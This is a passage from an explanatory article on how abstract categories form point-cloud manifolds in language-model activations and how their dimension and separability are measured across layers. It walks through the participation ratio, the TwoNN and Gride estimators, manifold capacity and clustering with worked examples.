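# Neural manifolds in language models: how abstract categories cluster and how their dimension changes across layers

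## What it means for a category to form a manifold

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Inside the model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. When the model processes many texts that have something in common, such as a hundred sentences that express joy, their points form a cloud that researchers call a category manifold. They study its size and shape, its distance from the clouds of other categories, and how these change from one stage of the model's computation to the next. Nobody gives a language model a list of emotions or topics when training it to predict text, so any order among the clouds comes from learning to predict better.

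### From text to a cloud of points

The models discussed here are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, and much later work uses the paper's terminology. Every token has its own residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens' streams (in models that generate text, only from earlier tokens to later ones), and then a small network processes each token separately. After the last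 layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

A token's activation, or hidden state, is its vector at a given layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model used in many of these studies, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of twelve tokens produces 384 activations. No single number among the 4,096 has to mean anything. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, together with the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A rotation changes the coordinates but preserves the distances and angles between points, which is a good reason to study the shape of a cloud of activations rather than its coordinates.

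Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, built clouds of this kind for emotions. They had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write sentences that each express joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise through situation and tone, without naming the emotion. One fear sentence concerns a blood test whose results arrive tomorrow, and one anger sentence sarcastically congratulates a sports team on its strategy of fumbling the ball. Some sentences are more explicit, such as one in which a joyful concert-goer is "over the moon". The dataset has two halves of 500 sentences, each with 100 per emotion. Running one half through Llama 3.1 8B and keeping one activation per sentence at layer 12 gives 500 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The 100 points from the joy sentences make up the joy manifold at that layer. Layer 13 gives a new set of 500 points, and therefore a new joy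 manifold.

Each sentence also has labels for its topic and its intent, such as literal or sarcastic. A category manifold depends on the labels people choose as much as on the model, because the same 500 points can be divided into five topic clouds or five emotion clouds. The blood-test sentence, for example, belongs to both fear and health.

### Which token, which contexts

A sentence has many tokens, so using one activation per sentence means deciding which position to take it from. The most common choice is the last token. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, a 2023 paper on the dimension of activations, gives the usual reason: the model makes its prediction from the last token, so the information that matters for the prediction should have collected there. In the emotion experiment, all 500 prompts end with the word "Category" and a colon. Because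 the last token is always the same, anything that distinguishes joy from fear at that position must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

The alternative is to average over all the tokens of the sentence, which dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. The two choices can give different answers. Kirsanov and colleagues compared plain sentences with sentences preceded by either a written instruction to classify the emotion or some solved examples. With sentence averages, the solved examples made the emotion clouds easier to separate in the early and middle layers, but the instruction had little effect. With the last token, the instruction also helped, from about layer 8 onward. Neither choice is always best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores sentences for environmental, social and governance content, got its best results on the environmental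 task from the last token, and on the other two from the highest value that each signal reached anywhere in the sentence.

When the category is a word, such as "dog", a researcher can read the activation at the word itself, but the result depends on whether the word is left in the input or replaced with a blank. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) collected 50 occurrences of each of 80 frequent words and passed them through BERT, an older model trained to fill in blanks. The 80 clouds of activations became less separable from layer to layer when the words were visible, and more separable when they were blanked out. A visible word enters the model as nearly the same vector every time, so its cloud starts out tight and spreads as the layers add context. A blank starts with no information about the word and gains it as the layers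 use the context to predict what is missing.

A word's manifold also depends on the contexts used to sample it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, sampled 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words and treated each word's 100 activations as its manifold. In a separate test, they put about 1,000 words into fixed framings, such as asking for a typical situation involving the word or the feelings it evokes. Abstract words departed further than concrete words from the average direction in which the framings shifted words, with rank correlations between −0.21 and −0.41 in four models. The effect is modest, but it means that changing the contexts will enlarge or reshape some manifolds more than others.

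### Three things called "the manifold"

Papers use the word "manifold" for at least three different objects. One is the *category manifold*, defined above as the set of activations that inputs sharing a category produce at one layer.

The *data manifold* is the cloud of activations that a whole varied sample of text, without labels, produces at one layer. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) builds it in the usual way. It takes a sample that represents natural language, keeps the last token's activation for each sequence, and stacks these into one table of points per layer. Such clouds occupy far fewer dimensions than the full activation space. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), which uses whole task datasets as its samples, reports about 5 to 38 dimensions in models whose activations have between 768 and 4,096 numbers.

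A *concept manifold* is the curve or surface that a graded or cyclic concept traces as its value changes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) formally defines a concept as a space Z of possible values, which a model represents through a map φ that sends different values to different points among the activations. If φ is also continuous, its image φ(Z) is the manifold. An interval of values gives a curve, a circle gives a loop and a rectangle gives a sheet, any of which may bend through more dimensions than the concept has. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, activations for prompts that state a temperature or a person's age fall along a line, and those for the days of the week fall around a circle.

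The days of the week show how a concept manifold relates to its category manifolds. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) draws the weekday ring by averaging the activations for each day and running a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) builds the same curve, then examines what lies around it in some 33,000 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. In units of the ring's radius, neighbouring averages are 0.90 apart, but the points for a single day scatter by 0.65 around their own average. In the plane of the ring, Tuesday's cloud therefore overlaps Monday's and Wednesday's, although the averages form a tidy circle. The ring is a concept manifold and the seven clouds are category manifolds, so it is correct to say both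 that the weekdays form a clean ring and that their clouds overlap.

Most of that scatter came from the surrounding text. When Gupta and colleagues swapped all seven days into each excerpt and subtracted the mean of the seven, the scatter fell to 0.23 and distinct clusters appeared, with little between them. They also looked for meanings that might fill the gaps. Stating an hour of the day moved a point by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and sentences that could have meant either of two days gave points close to one or the other. The part of the ring between Monday and Tuesday seems to be mostly interpolation by the curve fit. But weekdays have only seven discrete values, and a continuous concept, such as colour, may behave differently.

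Statements about dimension can cause the same confusion. Suppose that at some layer the cloud of each emotion flattens while the centres of the clouds spread out in new directions. The category manifolds have lost dimensions, but the data manifold may have gained some, so "dimension falls in the later layers" could be true of the categories but not of the data as a whole. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) therefore treats which notion to use as the first question to settle for language models. Another candidate is the cloud formed by the tokens of a single prompt, which *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) measures. Its dimension peaks in the early to middle layers, as does that of dataset-wide clouds, so the two are easy to confuse even though their points stand for different things.

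### What makes a category abstract

In this work, a category is more abstract the less the surface of the text determines what belongs to it. Occurrences of the word "dog" all share a spelling, so they form a category that is hardly abstract. Parts of speech are more abstract, since many English words can be either a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. In BERT, Mamou and colleagues saw part-of-speech clouds emerge most strongly for these ambiguous words. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) finds that, in more recent models, features of the local geometry alone are enough to recover a token's part of speech. Topics and emotions are more abstract still, since two sentences about health may share no content words.

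Some categories are not expressed by any word in the input. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows three pairs of grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The researchers read the activation at the bracket that closes the third pair, where the model has seen all the evidence for the rule. They averaged it over eight different sets of examples, so that each of 1,600 puzzles became one point. They then measured how often a puzzle's point lay closer to one with the same label than to one with a different label, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the early layers, labels for the grid's layout scored highest. In later layers, labels for the required operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, scored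 highest, peaking at 73.4% at layer 39.

To check whether puzzles that need the same operation simply look alike, Mondorf and colleagues limited the comparison to puzzles with similar grids. The score dropped only to 71.6%, while visual features alone reached about 60%. This is decent evidence that surface form does not determine the category, although 73% is far from a clean partition, and the experiment does not establish that the model uses this arrangement to solve anything. More surprisingly, the 16 concepts around which the researchers had designed the puzzles, such as "inside and outside", scored only 64.5% at layer 39. A human annotator assigned the intended concept to almost 97% of the puzzles, so activations need not divide along the categories that people find obvious.

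Another test for abstraction is to change the vocabulary but keep the rule. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one simple classifier to identify the rule from activations and another to identify the visible token. At a layer that represents the rule itself, the first classifier should still work when the words change, and the second should do poorly.

### The origin of the idea in neuroscience

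The vocabulary comes from research on vision. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) starts with the retina, which sends its output to the brain through about a million cells. Each glimpse of a face produces a pattern of firing across these cells, which can be treated as a point in a space of about a million dimensions. As the face turns from side to side and up and down, the point moves over a curved two-dimensional surface, and changes in size, position and lighting add further dimensions. This surface is called the object manifold. A second face has its own surface, and at the retina the two are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled together. They never cross, so the retina's output already contains the information about whose face it is, but no flat boundary can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox propose that the brain's visual areas transform the representation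 step by step until a flat boundary can separate the two surfaces.

Flat boundaries matter because a single neuron can implement one by adding up weighted inputs and firing when the sum exceeds a threshold. The final step of a language model is similar, since it scores each candidate token by a weighted sum of the values in the last activation.

In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) review how the idea of a manifold grew from the views of one object to whole categories, so that dogs of every breed, size and angle form one manifold and cats form another. They also describe manifold capacity theory, which relates the number of manifolds that flat boundaries can separate to the manifolds' size and dimension. Mamou and colleagues had applied this theory to language models in 2020.

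In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point. Chung and Abbott acknowledge that neural data often don't meet this definition, because the data are noisy and experimenters sample only a few stimuli, so they use the term "point-cloud manifolds" instead. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a neuroscience review, still distinguishes subspaces defined by an analyst's procedure from manifolds whose geometry or topology is reproducible. Language data probably fit the mathematical definition even less well. A face turning from one pose to another passes through every angle in between, which guarantees a continuous surface, but nothing guarantees a continuous path of sentences from fear of the blood test to some other fear. In studies of language models, "manifold" usually means a finite cloud of points, and it takes separate tests to determine whether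 a smooth surface underlies the cloud.

Researchers study these clouds in several ways. Some label the points and check at each layer whether a flat boundary separates the categories. Some estimate the clouds' dimension, and some ignore the labels and look at which groups the points form. Others compare models and stages of training, derive the clouds' shapes mathematically from the model's output vectors or from word statistics, or alter the activations and observe how the output changes.

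## How dimension, separability and clustering are measured

Common measures can give different values for the size or dimension of the same set of activations. Some measures of dimension use the spread of the whole set, and others use the distances between close neighbours. Measures of separability need labelled points, while density-peak clustering finds groups without labels.

### The participation ratio

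Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a cloud spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. The variance along each of these directions is an eigenvalue of the cloud's covariance matrix. The participation ratio reduces the list of eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … to one number:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, the square of their sum is 36 and the sum of their squares is 18, so the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. The cloud extends in three directions, but one dominates, so its effective dimension is 2. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a cloud stretched along a single line would give 1.

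A cloud of n points can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so the 100 joy sentences in the emotion experiment can't have a participation ratio above 99, even though each activation has 4,096 numbers. This limit makes it hard to compare clouds with different numbers of points.

### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

Intrinsic dimension depends on how data points fill the space near one another, not on the overall shape they form. Doubling the radius of a ball doubles its volume in one dimension, quadruples it in two and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten. In ten dimensions, most of a ball's volume therefore lies near its surface, and a point's nearest neighbour tends to be almost as far away as its second nearest. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* to build TwoNN, an estimator that needs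 only those two distances.

For each point, TwoNN divides the distance to the second neighbour by the distance to the first to get a ratio μ. If the density of points is roughly constant out to the second neighbour, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches the second. The chance that μ exceeds m is then the share of that ball's volume inside a smaller ball with the same centre and 1/m of the radius, which is m⁻ᵈ in d dimensions. For example, μ exceeds 2 for half the points in one dimension, a quarter in two dimensions, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The density doesn't affect μ, because squeezing the points together shortens both distances by the same factor.

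It follows that the natural logarithm of μ averages 1/d. The estimate is the number of points divided by the sum of the logarithms:

d ≈ N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

Suppose four points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.05 and 1.3. The logarithms are about 0.095, 0.182, 0.049 and 0.262, which add up to 0.589. Dividing the number of points, N = 4, by this sum gives an estimated dimension of about 6.8, though four points are far too few for a real estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing N with N − 1 removes a bias. This correction lowers the estimate here to 5.1, but it hardly matters with thousands of points. By the paper's variance formula, an estimate from 500 points has a standard deviation of about 4.5% of the true dimension if the assumptions hold.

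In the original, slightly different method, Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, take its slope as the dimension, and leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios. Leaving out those points can change the estimate a lot. For 2,500 points drawn from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, the estimate was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the top tenth. For a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, it was 2.01 either way, since a small enough patch of the roll is nearly flat.

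### Why a circle has both one dimension and two

The intrinsic dimension and the participation ratio differ for points spread evenly around a circle. Each point's nearest neighbours lie along the arc on either side of it, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the circle as a whole spans two dimensions. If its radius is 1, the variance is ½ along each of two axes, and the participation ratio is (½ + ½)² / (¼ + ¼) = 2.

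The participation ratio can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. A curve that winds evenly through ten dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 10. The participation ratio can also be the smaller of the two. A cloud with one eigenvalue of 100 and fifty eigenvalues of 1 has a participation ratio of only 2.2, although close neighbours can differ in 51 directions.

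A statement that "dimension falls" between two layers means little unless it names the measure. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) report both TwoNN, which measures local dimension, and the participation ratio, which measures global dimension. For a concept manifold such as the weekday ring, a low TwoNN dimension with a higher participation ratio suggests a bent curve, but noise and uneven density also make the two values differ.

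### Gride and the choice of scale

TwoNN works at the smallest scale that the sample allows, which makes it vulnerable to noise. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space and added a little random noise to all three coordinates. The true dimension is 1, because a single number determines where each point belongs on the spiral. TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99 because, at the distance between nearest neighbours, the noise had scattered the points in all three dimensions.

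Their remedy, called Gride, uses neighbours that are farther away. It compares the distance to a point's 2k-th neighbour with the distance to its k-th neighbour, and the user chooses k. Setting k = 1 gives TwoNN, while k = 16 compares the 32nd neighbour with the 16th. The ratio μ then follows a known probability distribution:

f(μ) = d(μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / (B(k, k) μ^((2k−1)d+1))

Here B(k, k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. No simple formula gives the best d, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable.

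Researchers usually compute the estimate for several values of k and look for a range where it stays roughly constant. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) selects k from such a plateau for each model and checkpoint. Facco and colleagues had earlier varied the scale by thinning the sample instead, so that the remaining neighbours were farther apart. They took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With subsamples of around 1,000 points, the estimate settled at 2. With more points it rose, because neighbours were so close that noise dominated the distances between them.

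*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) notes that TwoNN is more likely than Gride to satisfy the assumption of constant density, because it uses a smaller neighbourhood. A larger neighbourhood may also include a bend in the curve or part of another category's cloud. The best choice of k depends on which variations count as noise, and in language that is partly a matter of judgement. For example, someone studying emotion would treat a sentence's wording as noise, but someone studying style would not.

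Many studies use an older, related method, the Levina–Bickel maximum-likelihood estimator. It compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distances to all the closer neighbours, not just one. It can give a different estimate from Gride on the same data with the same k.

### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how easily flat boundaries separate category manifolds. It extends a result about single points. A perceptron, the simplest neural classifier, outputs +1 on one side of a flat boundary through the origin and −1 on the other. It can reproduce only some of the 2ᴾ ways to label P points with +1 and −1.

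Cover's counting theorem gives the number of two-class labellings of P points that a hyperplane through the origin can produce. For points in general position in N dimensions, this number is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients (P−1 choose j) for j from 0 to N−1. For example, four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and a line through the origin can produce 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of them. The share of labellings that can be produced is exactly half whenever P = 2N. When N is large, this share drops abruptly from nearly all when P is below 2N to almost none when P is above it. The critical ratio P/N is called the capacity, and it equals 2 for single points.

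Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, replaced the points with whole manifolds, each of which must fall entirely on one side of the boundary. The hardest case is a flat sheet that extends infinitely in D directions. A boundary with the whole sheet on one side must run parallel to it, which uses up D dimensions. With P sheets, N − PD dimensions remain for separation, and setting P = 2(N − PD) gives a capacity P/N of 2/(1 + 2D). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a perceptron could separate about 8,192 points but only about 390 ten-dimensional sheets.

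Actual clouds have a limited size and fall between these extremes. To find where, Chung and colleagues used methods from statistical physics. In their theory, each manifold affects the best boundary through a single point, called the anchor point, which lies in the manifold or in the region its points enclose. If the other manifolds move, so do the best boundary and the anchor point. The manifold radius is the typical distance of the anchor points from the manifold's centre, relative to the length of the centre vector. The manifold dimension describes how many directions the anchor points spread in. Both can differ from what principal component analysis would give, because they depend mostly on the parts of the cloud that make separation difficult.

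Spread reduces a perceptron's capacity in much the same way as requiring every point to lie at least a distance κ from the boundary. A formula by Gardner, which Chung and colleagues build on, gives the capacity for single points under this requirement. It falls from 2 at κ = 0 to about 0.52 at κ = 1, where κ = 1 is the typical distance between a centre and a random boundary. For small manifolds of high dimension, a radius R and a dimension D have about the same effect as a required distance of R√D. A radius of 0.1 with 100 dimensions and a radius of 0.2 with 25 dimensions both give R√D = 1, and so a capacity of about 0.5. Halving the radius therefore helps as much as dividing the dimension by four. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which capacity stays constant as long as R√D does.

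The 2017 theory assumes that the manifolds have random positions and orientations. Emotion categories probably don't, since the centres for fear and sadness may well point in similar directions. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed a later version of the theory, GLUE, in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*. According to *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, which applies GLUE to brain recordings, GLUE links classification error to the correlations between manifolds as well as to their individual shapes.

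### Capacity for two classes, and the difference from a probe

With only two categories, such as true and false, counting manifolds per dimension no longer makes much sense. Chun and colleagues instead use N*, a quantity from Chou and colleagues' work. It is the smallest number of dimensions in which the two categories' point clouds typically remain separable after a random projection. The capacity is 2/N*, so if N* is 10, the capacity is 0.2.

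N* can be calculated without projecting the activations. The calculation multiplies each activation by its label, +1 or −1, and forms the cone of all sums of these signed points with non-negative weights. It then draws a random vector from a standard normal distribution, finds the point in the cone closest to it, and squares that point's distance from the origin. N* is the average of these squared distances over many random vectors.

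For example, if there are only two activations, one from each class, and they are at right angles, the cone is a quarter of a plane. A random vector in that plane falls inside the cone a quarter of the time. The closest point in the cone is then the vector itself, and its squared length averages 2. Half the time the closest point is on an edge of the cone, with an average squared length of 1, and in the remaining quarter it is the origin. The overall average is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1, so N* is 1 and the capacity is 2, the same as for single points in Cover's theorem.

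Now suppose the two activations point in almost the same direction. After the sign change they point in nearly opposite directions, and the cone widens to almost half the plane. N* rises to 1.5 and the capacity falls to 1.33. If the original activations point in opposite directions, N* falls to 0.5 and the capacity rises to 4. So correlated centres make two categories harder to separate, even if neither cloud has any width.

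A trained linear probe can use all the dimensions, so it can rely on a single direction that distinguishes the categories, however small the gap along it. If two wide clouds overlapped in 4,095 dimensions and were separated by a thin gap in the last one, a good probe would classify every point correctly. But a random projection to 50 dimensions would mix that gap with variation from the other dimensions, so the capacity would be low. Chun and colleagues saw this kind of divergence while a model was reasoning, when capacity fell after each step but probe accuracy stayed high.

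Another weakness of probes is that they can fit even random labels in high-dimensional spaces. By Cover's theorem, a flat boundary can reproduce any labelling of 256 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions. Accuracy on the training data is therefore meaningless, and researchers must test the probe on new examples. They must also choose how to train and regularise it. Chun and colleagues prefer capacity because it doesn't require training, adjusting settings or splitting the data into training and test sets.

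Without held-out data, however, capacity does not show that the same boundary would work for new sentences. It also depends on the number of points. For 256 structureless points with random labels, N* is about 128 and the capacity is 0.016; doubling the number of points would halve the capacity. Capacities are therefore comparable only between clouds with the same number of points. Shuffling the labels gives a useful baseline.

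### Finding clusters and scoring them

Density-peak clustering defines a cluster as a dense region surrounded by sparser ones, and the user does not have to specify the number of clusters. The version common in language model research first estimates the intrinsic dimension of the data, often with TwoNN or Gride.

The next step is to estimate the density at each point from the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is shorter where points are crowded together. In d dimensions, the density is proportional to k divided by the d-th power of that distance. A point that is denser than all its neighbours becomes a provisional peak. Every other point joins the same cluster as its nearest denser neighbour, so following these links always leads to a peak.

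Random fluctuations produce many false peaks, and the last step merges them. For two adjacent clusters, the method finds the saddle, which is the densest point on the border between them. If the lower peak does not rise above the saddle by more than the statistical error, the method merges the two clusters.

Suppose the 25th neighbour is at a distance of 1.0 from the peak and 1.1 from the saddle. The logarithms of the two densities then differ by d × log 1.1, or about 0.095d, where d is the estimated dimension. With 25 neighbours, each logarithm has an error of roughly 1/√25 = 0.2. If the user requires a difference of 1.6 times the combined error of 0.4, the threshold is 0.64. In ten dimensions the difference is 0.95 and the clusters stay separate, but in five dimensions it is 0.48 and they merge. An error in the estimated dimension can therefore change the number of clusters, even when the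 distances are the same. The result also depends on the number of neighbours and the strictness of the threshold.

To find out whether the clusters match human labels, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It counts pairs of items. Suppose that six items have the labels A, A, A, B, B, B, and the method puts them in clusters 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2. The six items form 15 pairs:

| Count | Pairs |
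|---|---|
| Same label | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Same cluster | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Same label and same cluster | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Expected in the last row by chance | 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 |
| Maximum used for scaling | (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5 |

Dividing the excess over chance by the largest possible excess gives the index, (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. Only one item is out of place, and the two groupings treat 10 of the 15 pairs the same way, so the uncorrected score would be 0.67. The correction matters because even random groupings agree on many pairs.

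ARI can be low even when every cluster contains only one label. If a method divides four items labelled A and four labelled B into four pairs, each with a single label, the ARI is 0.36. The same kind of split would occur if a model grouped law questions by branch of law while the human label was "law". Inspecting the clusters can show whether they mix labels or subdivide them.

### How far to trust a dimension estimate

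The number of points needed to fill a space evenly grows exponentially with its dimension, so neighbour-based estimators have too few points when the dimension is high. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, tested this on artificial point clouds of known dimension in a 768-dimensional space. True dimensions of 5, 15, 40 and 80 produced estimates of 5, 14, 28 and 45. Denti and colleagues recommend treating estimates as lower bounds when the dimension is large and the sample size is fixed. A rise from 10 to 14 between layers is fairly easy to interpret, but an estimate of 45 could reflect a true dimension near 80.

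Other estimators have similar problems. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) tested three of them on a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud with 15,000 reference points. The maximum-likelihood estimator gave values well below 100. With very small neighbourhoods, one of the other two underestimated the dimension and the other overestimated it, so the main experiments used 1,000 neighbours per point. The choice of estimator can also change which layer appears to have the highest dimension, as happened with two of the estimators in one of the three language models.

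Data without hidden structure can also produce a low dimension estimate. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) compared two sets of 300-dimensional word vectors with random data that had the same covariance but no other structure. For 2,000 random points, the maximum-likelihood estimator gave dimensions between 61 and 71. An estimate of 65 for real word vectors would therefore not be evidence that they lie on a curved 65-dimensional surface.

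Sample size can greatly change the estimated dimension. Quemy applied TwoNN to the token embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The median estimate was 161 with 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, 78 with 4,000 and 28 with 16,000. The full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gave 14. In a small sample, a token's nearest neighbours are farther away and may belong to a different part of the point cloud. Studies that compare layers usually use the same inputs for every layer, which keeps the sample size constant, but the density of the points can still differ between layers.

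Outlier dimensions, which are coordinates or directions with far more variance than the rest, mainly distort the participation ratio. Adding a direction with variance 100 to the earlier cloud with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1 lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.12, although the original three directions are unchanged. Language models are prone to this problem, and Quemy notes that a few directions carry most of the variance between token embeddings. A fall in the participation ratio from one layer to the next can therefore mean that variance has grown along a single direction. A simple check is to recalculate the ratio without the largest few eigenvalues. Outlier dimensions can also distort neighbour-based estimates, because a very large coordinate influences which points count as neighbours.

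### Whether the clouds are manifolds at all

Within each connected piece of a mathematical manifold, the dimension is the same around every point. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether this holds for the input embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lay within a given radius as that radius increased. On a manifold, the logarithm of the count increases linearly with the logarithm of the radius, and the slope is the dimension. A significant change of slope at a small enough radius is evidence against a manifold with only gentle curvature.

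The estimated dimension varied widely. In GPT-2, at small radii, it was below 20 for a quarter of the tokens and above 531 for another quarter. But the formal test rejected the manifold hypothesis at only 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and at between 33 and 54 tokens in each of the other models, or about one in a thousand. A looser hypothesis allows the dimension to drop as the radius grows, as it would for a surface with noise around it. The test rejected this hypothesis at 19 points in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia. Some of the tokens involved, such as "affect" and "monitor", have several meanings or grammatical roles.

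Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection can mean strong curvature instead of a true break in the surface, and that failing to reject proves nothing. They also prove that breaks among the embeddings can persist into a model's output under certain conditions. They predict that prompts with irregular tokens will produce less stable responses, but leave testing this to future work.

Quemy traces most of the variation in GPT-2 to a different cause. Some tokens have embeddings much shorter than the rest, so they lie near the origin, in what he calls a hub. Suppose most embeddings have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Two of them are then about 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1 away from anything near the origin. A typical token's two nearest neighbours are therefore both in the hub, at almost the same distance. The ratio of the two distances is close to 1 and its logarithm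 is close to 0, so the estimated dimension becomes very large.

When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of GPT-2's embeddings and ran Robinson and colleagues' test on 4,000 tokens, the median dimension at small radii fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. The number of formal rejections barely changed, from three to two. Removing the short embeddings also eliminated an apparent effect of model size. In an earlier analysis, the dimension of Pythia's embeddings rose from 27 to 122 as the models grew from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, but without the short embeddings it stayed between about 10 and 17. Scaling every embedding to the same length had nearly the same effect.

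Much of the evidence that local dimension varies, at least in GPT-2, thus comes from how the estimate treats short vectors. A few irregular tokens remain unexplained. Both papers concern input embeddings, so the irregularities and the hub may not carry over to the activations in later layers.

*Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) argues that intrinsic dimension is undefined, not just hard to measure, for points that a group of symmetries generates from one another. An idealised set of weekday averages, for example, would be seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Each point's two nearest neighbours would be equally far away, so every ratio of their distances would be 1 and the TwoNN formula would divide by zero.

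Even an accurate dimension estimate does not show that the points form a manifold. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a study of two-digit arithmetic in three language models, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) object that recent work still applies the word "manifold" to statistics of nearest-neighbour distances without recovering curvature, topology or geodesics (the shortest paths along a surface). They make this objection in a single sentence of an appendix, about REMA, a 2025 framework for interpreting how models reason. The objection is correct, because a cloud of points with a TwoNN estimate of 5 might be a smooth surface, several surfaces that cross, or a cluster with no surface.

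Kumar and colleagues' method compares named shapes, such as circles, helices and tori, and accepts one only if it explains the data much better than a smooth curve with no repeating pattern. It also tests whether the shape belongs to the concept being studied or to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape that seems to represent the digit may instead represent that product. Without preprocessing, some information about the concept was linearly decodable in 89% of the cases they examined. However, in the 1,330 cases where they could test whether the shape belonged to the concept, it did in only 19%. These figures depend on which related concepts they chose to remove, but a successful probe is clearly far from enough to establish a manifold.

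Despite these objections, researchers can still measure the spread, local dimension and separability of a category's cloud and compare them with those of other clouds. The comparison needs equal sample sizes, the same neighbourhood scale and suitable controls, such as shuffled labels for capacity or random data with matched covariance for dimension. It does not require the cloud to be smooth or to have the same dimension everywhere. In this weaker sense, an intrinsic dimension of 12 means that, on average and at the chosen scale, distances between neighbours behave as they would in a 12-dimensional space.

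## Separability of labelled categories layer by layer

Studies of labelled categories start with a set of labels, such as emotions or parts of speech, and measure how easily flat boundaries separate the corresponding clouds of activations at each layer. DiCarlo and Cox expected the brain's visual areas to make objects more separable step by step. In language models, separability rises with depth in some experiments and falls in others. Much of the difference depends on what the model has to predict from a given token, since categories tend to become more separable where they help with that prediction and less separable otherwise.

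### Words and parts of speech

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* covered five models: BERT, three of its variants (RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT) and the first GPT. They are tiny by current standards, with activations of 768 numbers and at most twelve layers, but the experiments show clearly how the same labels can give opposite trends in separability across layers.

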